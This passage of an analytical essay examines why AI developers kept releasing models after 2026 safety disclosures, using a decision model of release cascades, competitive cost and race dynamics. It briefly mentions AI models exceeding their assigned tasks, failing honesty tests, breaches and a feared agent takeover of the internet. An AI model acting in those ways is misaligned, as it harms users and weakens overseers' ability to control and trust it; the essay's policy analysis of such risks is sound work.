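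Anthropic's last measure was to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei called the wait a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wants everyone to wait much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

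The six-week delay applies only to pretraining, although several headlines described it as a delay to a release. A model that starts pretraining in January would normally reach customers months later, so any effect on release dates will show up in 2027.

### What caused the training delay

Amodei wrote that the training delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", nor to a credible concern that one had occurred. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. If this is right, no single incident triggered the delay, though the summer's incidents could have helped raise the standard.

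The publication of METR's study can't have caused the delay either. Tech Trenches found the delay in the prospectus that Anthropic filed for its stock market listing on 26 October, ten days before the study came out. The prospectus said that Anthropic had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect it better against theft. METR had been working inside the company since August, so its questions may have had some influence, but there is no public evidence that they did.

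Anthropic's pause in general releases was different because the company acted on a private signal, a specific weakness it had found in its own classifiers.

Outsiders can't confirm how long the training delay is. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins. It still believes the company changed its schedule in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on their later training anyway. METR's finding that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October makes this plausible.

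Another commenter answered that the delay was only one of several sacrifices. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. This supports the commenter's point, since a company would hardly need to reassign that many people just to look cautious. Business Today reports that Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

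Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports. But Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking MSCI's global indexes had to buy the shares by the close, so the rise can't show what investors thought of the delay.

### What rivals released in the meantime

Google released more models that autumn than either of its main competitors. It introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October (Free Press Journal, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*) and had released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November. The flagship, Carbon, came out in late October, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026). Hydrogen is for quick everyday requests. Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) announced Neon on 18 November. Neon is the mid-tier model between Carbon and Hydrogen, and it replaced Argon after seven weeks.

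Google tested Neon for problems its competitors had disclosed. Neon went beyond what it had been asked to do in about 9 out of 10,000 cases, and it had a 99.2% pass rate for honesty. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over much the same two problems but hadn't published comparable figures. Google also limited a version of Neon built for security work to vetted professionals. Mediasat notes that nobody outside Google had verified the results, and it isn't clear whether Google would have run these tests without OpenAI's example.

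OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*). Both models reached paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers that day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI had skipped one flagship and released its successor about seven weeks after resuming training. It also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a less powerful model from the skipped generation.

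Competition had intensified while OpenAI was fixing its safeguards. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Google's Carbon, which launched at a lower price, had overtaken the original Astra on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had beaten the original Astra on some coding tests. In mid-November, Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Neon with 61. All three had come out within nine days of each other.

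Anthropic itself had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month when it would otherwise have started pretraining. Scripps News noted that the company had kept updating its best models in recent months, even though it had now paused general releases. The pause may have started after 9 November or may cover only models more capable than Fable 5.2. Anthropic didn't say which models it was holding back.

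Rivals also kept releasing during OpenAI's 11-day suspension of training in September. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led to the suspension, which OpenAI had not yet announced. Google introduced Argon on the day OpenAI resumed training.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places on the November index, so no model from Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer had passed them during the pauses. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. If the American companies paused for six weeks, a Chinese developer at the average distance would still be more than five months behind. DeepSeek's release of V4 Pro after the Hugging Face breach is therefore weaker evidence about the frontier than the release of Grok 4.6 or Opus 5.

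### What the dates leave out

Companies plan launches months ahead, so by the time of a disclosure, a developer may have already trained and tested a model and promised it to customers. It could still cancel the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but a release within days of a disclosure mostly reflects earlier decisions. xAI launched Grok 4 the day after Grok's antisemitic posts, so it can't have prepared the model in response to them. A disclosure is more likely to affect the model after next, and by then there may have been several more disclosures.

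The table can't include holds that nobody announced. In the worked example, after a disclosure reopens the cascade, the next developer holds back 42% of the time, so there should be about three holds for every four releases. The public record has far fewer. But Mythos spent about two months on hold before the public heard of it, and METR learned of Anthropic's three unreleased models only because the company gave it access. A rival could have held back a model after the Hugging Face breach without telling anyone.

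Counting restricted launches as releases makes developers look faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to selected partners 14 days after the Fable 5 order and to everyone after 27. In 2023, Meta offered LLaMA only to approved researchers, and Google opened Bard through a waiting list. But counting only general releases would hide that a company had already started giving outsiders access to a model.

It is also unknown what companies would have released without the disclosures. Astra came out 44 days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face breach, which is within the usual seven weeks. But OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks during that time and tightened its controls, so it might have released Astra in August without the breach. Every leading developer saw the same news, so there is no unaffected company to compare OpenAI with.

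Fourteen waits ranging from 0 to 100 days can't show statistically whether the disclosures delayed releases. Even if the waits were independent, their average of 33 days would be consistent with either no delay or a delay of about three weeks for the company concerned. The table could easily miss a three-week delay, which is half as long as the training delay that Amodei called "very substantial".

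## Why most disclosures did not stop releases

Releases continued after nearly every disclosure, for several possible reasons. A company may carry on after a rival's bad news because it already knew, blames the rival for the problem, or has strengthened its own safeguards. Good news may have cancelled out the bad, or the company may put too much trust in a long run of earlier releases. It may also think it would lose too much by holding back alone. Companies would behave differently under each explanation, so the events of 2023 to 2026 can help distinguish them.

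### Developers who already knew

A disclosure doesn't change the minds of people who already know what it reveals. If a company's managers learned of a problem weeks before the public did, they would probably have made any changes to their plans at that point.

The companies that made the disclosures may have reacted before the public announcements rather than in the weeks after them. Anthropic was already holding Mythos back before it announced the model, and its managers knew of its three breaches before the public did.

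Rivals could not have known the details, but they may have expected something similar. Suppose a rival thought a finding was 90% likely if the risk was unacceptable and 80% likely if it was acceptable. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.1. AISI's results for Mythos Preview may have been similarly weak evidence to a company whose own models were improving at programming just as quickly.

The Hugging Face breach did surprise at least one rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave it as one of two reasons he now wanted AI development to slow down. The other was how quickly AI was speeding up its own development. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little about the dangers from them. His change of mind makes it hard to believe that rivals had nothing to learn.

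### Rivals who blamed one company

A developer that blames an incident on another company's carelessness has no reason to change its own plans. Meta blamed a contractor for its breach, and Google did not regard its own breach as misalignment, so both may have thought they had little to learn from these incidents.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that it would be a mistake to treat the Hugging Face breach as one company's failure, and that every leading developer should act as if it had happened to them. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after he published the essay. If he meant what he wrote, the company was not dismissing the breach as OpenAI's problem.

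Amodei's essay suggests a better reason. He was worried about what a similar group of agents could do in 6 to 12 months, when it might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A warning about future models is a weak reason to hold back a current release, and the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger were also about future models.

### Safeguards instead of a hold

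Developers may have taken the warnings seriously and responded with better protection. If so, they would probably have released models a little late and on stricter terms, and held back only those they couldn't make safe enough.

In 2026, companies often responded by adding safeguards, restricting capabilities or moving resources towards safety. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked, and it added a classifier before restoring access in July. OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cyber functions from most users. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety when it paused training in August. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI put a quarter of its production engineering projects on hold during a security drive. In Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry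 To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk predicts that research won't slow but that companies could keep new capabilities out of public products.

Faith in safeguards can make a developer harder to dissuade from a release. In the worked example, the third developer has seen two releases and has worrying tests of its own. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 2.3 is normally enough to make it reconsider. If it believes that new safeguards would fix the problem in a quarter of the cases where the risk is otherwise unacceptable, the warning needs a ratio of 4.7. If it believes they would fix the problem in half of those cases, no warning about the model alone will be enough, because releasing always looks at least as good as holding. Only evidence that the safeguards themselves fail could change its mind.

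The holds also support this explanation. Anthropic paused general releases in November because its classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over faults in the model's behavior, which a misuse filter would not have fixed. Both companies seem to have based release decisions on whether they trusted their protections.

That trust may not have been justified, since Anthropic overlooked a gap in one classifier for eleven months. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he sees no good argument from Amodei that this will stay true, or that Anthropic would notice if it didn't.

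This explains the developers that changed their safeguards after a warning. It says little about a rival that released on its usual terms.

### Good news and long runs

Equally strong reassurance cancels out a warning. If this is why most disclosures did not stop releases, we would expect developers to have continued releasing when reassurance followed a warning and hesitated when it did not.

Good news could explain why releases continued in the first half of 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 without a disaster, and the US government approved Fable 5 after officials tested its safeguards. September is harder to explain this way. Coxon resigned on the 8th, Hubinger backed him the next day, Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace on the 12th, and Google's breaches became public on the 18th. No good news in those ten days came close to offsetting these events, yet Anthropic and Google both launched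 leading models within two weeks. They had probably settled their launch plans earlier, in which case reassurance that arrived in September didn't keep the launches going.

Developers might also have counted every past release as separate evidence of safety. If so, with each release they would have needed stronger evidence to hold the next model back. After ten releases, a developer that made this mistake would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4,800. A failed alignment test is unlikely to be that strong, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after one round of failed tests, which suggests that it did not make this mistake.

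Responses grew stronger over time. From 2023 to 2025 companies mostly fixed the fault and carried on, whereas in 2026 they paused training, restricted models and cancelled a launch. The 2026 disclosures were also much more serious, so the two periods are hard to compare. Overcounting could still explain why no rival visibly held back a model over another company's news. No executive quoted here cited rivals' releases as proof of safety, but one who relied on them would be unlikely to say so in public.

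### What holding alone costs

So far in the worked example, a developer loses nothing by holding back. Suppose instead that it gains 1 if it releases and the risk is acceptable, loses 1 if it releases and the risk is unacceptable, and loses *c* if it holds back while its rivals release.

If the developer thinks there is a probability *p* that the risk is acceptable, releasing is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average. Holding is worth −*c*. The developer therefore releases whenever *p* is above (1 − *c*)/2.

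After two informative releases, a third developer with worrying test results puts the probability at 0.70, or odds of 7 to 3. To make the developer hold back, a public warning must lower those odds to (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*), which requires a likelihood ratio of 7/3 × (1 + *c*)/(1 − *c*).

| Cost of holding alone (*c*) | Developer releases if its belief is above | Likelihood ratio needed to reopen | How often the warning must be right |
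|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 5.4 | 84% |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 9.3 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 21 | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | No uncertain warning is enough | – |

At *c* = 0.8, a developer treats missing out while rivals release as four-fifths as bad as releasing a model whose risk is unacceptable. It goes ahead even if it thinks there is an 85% chance that the release is a mistake. At *c* = 1, it goes ahead if there is any chance that the risk is acceptable.

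A modest cost of holding prevents most of the warnings in the earlier examples from reopening the question of whether to release. An independent incident had a likelihood ratio of 3.7, and an insider's warning made at great personal sacrifice had one of 2.3. Either would be enough to reopen the question if holding had no cost, but not at *c* = 0.4.

If developers lose nothing by holding a model back (*c* = 0), a warning of 2.3 makes the next developer hold back 42% of the time, but at *c* = 0.4 it never does. If just four of the disclosures had independently reopened a cascade at *c* = 0, the chance that no rival would then have held back is about 11%. No rival visibly held back, which favours competition over pure copying as the explanation, though rivals may have held models back in secret.

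### Why a race should reassure nobody

The table assumes that the first two developers released because their tests were good. In a race they might have released anyway.

Suppose that, from the start, every developer expects the others to release and so would lose 0.8 by holding back. If the first developer's tests are worrying, it puts the probability of acceptable risk at 0.30, well above the threshold of 0.10, so it releases. It would also have released with good tests, so its rivals learn nothing from the release. The same is true of the second developer, and the public belief stays at 0.50 however many models come out.

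A third developer that understands this needs a warning of only 3.9, rather than 21, to hold back its release when its tests are worrying. It faces the same competitive pressure as before, but it no longer mistakes its rivals' haste for a sign of good test results.

A strong race and a cascade partly exclude each other, because executives who believe that everyone is releasing under pressure can't consistently treat those releases as evidence that the risk is acceptable. If they do both, someone could point out the mistake without any new facts about AI.

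### Rules that depend on rivals

The clause in OpenAI's safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements after a rival's poorly protected release fits competition better than learning.

A second argument for the clause is that if a dangerous system is already on the market, another one may add little harm. In the worked example, a developer that thinks half of the harm would happen anyway loses 0.5 instead of 1 from a wrong release, so it needs a warning of 4.7 to hold back, even if it loses nothing by holding back. If *c* is also 0.4, it needs a warning of about 33.

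OpenAI promised to check the overall risk before making any adjustment, which limits this argument. But several developers could each judge their own contribution to be small while the total risk grew. OpenAI also promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to see whether it ever relies on the clause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the new policy replaced a fixed trigger for stopping training with more flexible responses.

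GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* sets out the company's reasoning that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic slowed down to add protection while the others didn't, it would fall behind, and less responsible companies could take the lead. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

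In the example, the new policy lets Anthropic count *c*, which the old pledge required it to ignore. A large lead makes *c* small because the company can wait and still be ahead. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept an appendix on competitors, so Anthropic's rules already allowed for competition when the summer's warnings arrived.

Rivals also lost useful evidence. A developer that always acts on its own tests keeps giving the others evidence, like the revealers in the model by Peres and colleagues. While the pledge stood, a release by Anthropic suggested that it was satisfied with its tests and safeguards. After February, a release could also mean that a competitor was close behind.

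People disagree about how much the new version really changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant thought it would be odd if a promise to delay "if needed" lapsed whenever other companies refused to delay. Another had pointed out that earlier writing on such promises also discussed escape clauses. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, endorsed the view that Anthropic had "stopped pretending" to have limits at which it would pause alone. If he is right, the pledge should never have reassured rivals much.

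The company later acted more cautiously than its new rules required. In November it delayed pretraining without waiting for anyone else. By then it was narrowly ahead on one leading index, which made the delay a little easier. However, StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### What executives said about pacing

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and that coordinated pacing would let developers make time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. The day before the essay came out, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff about a possible voluntary pause with rival companies, although agreement might be hard to reach.

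On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the argument in more detail in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They complained that they were making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. They wanted shared standards so that more careful developers wouldn't be at a competitive disadvantage, and they gave OpenAI's September pause as an example of what the company had lost by being cautious.

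In the worked example, a developer's beliefs about its rivals can affect its decision as much as far stronger evidence of danger would. Suppose a developer loses 0.8 by holding alone, but nothing if its rivals hold too. If it is sure they will release, it needs a warning of strength 21 to hold. If it thinks there is an even chance that they will hold, its expected loss is 0.4 and it needs a warning of only 5.4. If it is sure they will hold, 2.3 is enough.

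A company may also keep going for safety reasons. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley imagined a company that sees about an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome, so even a company that cared only about safety would have reason to continue. Coxon described much the same attitude among his colleagues at Anthropic. The argument's weakness is that every company can make it. If two companies each believe they are the safer one, both will go ahead even though at least one of them is wrong.

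Amodei argued in November that competition can also encourage responsible practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a race to the top. It would make it easier for a company to hold back a model, since the company might lose customers but gain staff.

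Less demanding measures spread this way more readily. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like that of employees, and Altman promised to match the commitment the same day. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI also responded to the training delay within hours, but it proposed shared limits instead of delaying its own training. Mowshowitz wrote that even the evaluators were not getting full employee-like access, because the companies had intellectual property to protect.

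### Who gains from blaming competition

A company that blames its rivals has an excuse for releasing and an argument for rules that would slow those rivals down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives made the danger worse, but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya went further, accusing Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

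The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) describes critics of the July statement "Pacing the Frontier" who thought the industry was asking the US government to stop work that it could stop on its own. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, and reports Altman's view that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety.

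The companies' behaviour limits how much their excuse can explain. A developer that holds a model back must have a *c* below 1 − 2*p*. If OpenAI thought there was a one-in-five chance that GPT-6.1 Astra was fit to release, then its decision to shelve the model implies a *c* below 0.6, well short of the point at which no warning could work. However, OpenAI still had the original Astra to sell, and *c* might be higher for a company without a substitute.

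They also gave something up to be cautious. OpenAI lost training time in September, and ABC News reports that it put off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic did go public, raising $81.3 billion on 19 November, according to UA.News, and Amodei published his second essay eleven days later. That timing gives investors a reason to be suspicious, but OpenAI still lost the training time.

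Competition can pressure developers not to delay a release, and executives can also exaggerate that pressure because it suits them. A binding agreement to delay releases in response to the same evidence would help show how much of the pressure was real. If developers still released at the old pace, knowing that their rivals had to hold back, competition would have been mostly an excuse.

OpenAI's November proposal was too vague for such a test. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set thresholds that a developer could pass only by showing that its safeguards were sufficient. Constantin noted that they didn't specify the first threshold, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei was firmer on enforcement and wanted the rules in law, which UA.News quotes him as saying was the only way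 to make sure that most companies complied.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

Public information can also make competition worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) shows how, using a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Teams may also feel enmity, a dislike of losing to each other. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, while at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

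Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.25. If the leader chooses a high level of safety, the other team can overtake by cutting its own. It will want to whenever the leader's safety is above the lead divided by the enmity, so the leader stays at that level. With an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. With an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 50%. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe without giving the other team a reason to overtake.

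Armstrong and his colleagues found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own, because a team that knows exactly how it compares with its rivals also knows how much safety it must give up to win.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied the same question in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They found that teams that learn they are far apart compete less and can be safer, but teams that learn they are close may cut safety to get ahead. With an enmity of 0.5 in the earlier model, for example, a known lead of 0.5 removes the danger, while a known lead of 0.05 makes a disaster 90% likely. Emery-Xu and his colleagues concluded that making capabilities public is often more dangerous than letting each team know only its own. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory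 much more likely.

These models cover information on who is ahead, and nobody in them learns that the technology is riskier than they had thought. The cascade model is about information on danger. A real disclosure often contains both kinds of information, as METR's study of Anthropic did.

A disclosure's warning about risk can be offset by what it reveals about rivals' progress. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 4 is strong enough to reopen the question of whether to release if the loss from holding alone is 0.2. If the same disclosure shows a developer that its rivals are closer than it thought, and the loss rises to 0.4, the warning is too weak.

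OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores carries some of this risk, although public benchmarks already showed that the leading companies were close. The bigger unknown is what each company has not released. If OpenAI's scores revealed a large hidden lead, rivals might give up or might hurry to catch up. The simple race model covers only the first response.

Information about a rival's precautions and intentions is different because it can reduce what a developer loses by holding back a release. This is part of the case for embedded evaluators, whom Amodei considered essential for verifying any promise to slow down. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a more far-reaching scheme. A developer whose model failed a set of dangerous-capability tests would pause some of its work, and other developers would hear about it and pause related work too. They would resume only after someone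 had analysed the danger and taken adequate precautions.

If every developer kept to such a scheme, the disadvantage of holding back alone would almost disappear, and a warning that is right 70% of the time could be enough to stop a release, where otherwise it would have to be right 95% of the time. But such a warning would also be a false alarm in 30% of the cases where the risk was acceptable, and each false alarm would stop the whole industry instead of one company. Developers might accept that for a short pause to check the evidence, but probably not for a long one.
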